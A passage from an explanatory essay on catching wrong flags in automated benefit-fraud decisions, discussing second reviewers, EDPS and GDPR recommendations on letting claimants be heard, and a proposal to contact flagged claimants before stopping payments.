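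Adding a second reviewer is a faster check. The EDPS distinguishes reviewers who work in sequence, where one confirms or challenges the other's decision, from those who judge the case without seeing each other's answers. If two caseworkers each catch 28 per cent of wrong flags and miss them independently, together they catch 48 per cent. But their misses won't be independent if they read the same incomplete file. In the earlier example, an office had about 160 wrong flags and only about 60 of the errors showed in the files, so no number of readers could catch more than 38 per cent without phoning someone.

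For those errors, the office needs a way for claimants to submit their own facts. The GDPR lets people give their point of view on some automated decisions, and the EDPS recommends simple feedback forms, clear appeals and a way to report suspected errors anonymously. It also recommends that organisations tell people what changed as a result. The proposals are sensible, but the EDPS gives no evidence of how many wrong decisions they prevent. HMRC's later phone line for parents doesn't show this either, because HMRC changed other things at the same time.

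The timing of the question probably matters more than the form. Most legal rights to be heard begin after the decision, when a claimant may already have missed his rent, and he has to start the process himself. An office could instead contact everyone it has flagged and wait a week for a reply before stopping any payments. A few fraudsters would receive an extra week's money. The office could estimate that cost by trying the delay on a random half of its flags, and it would also learn how many claimants had a good answer. The person who takes the call must be able to cancel the flag or pass the facts directly to someone who can.
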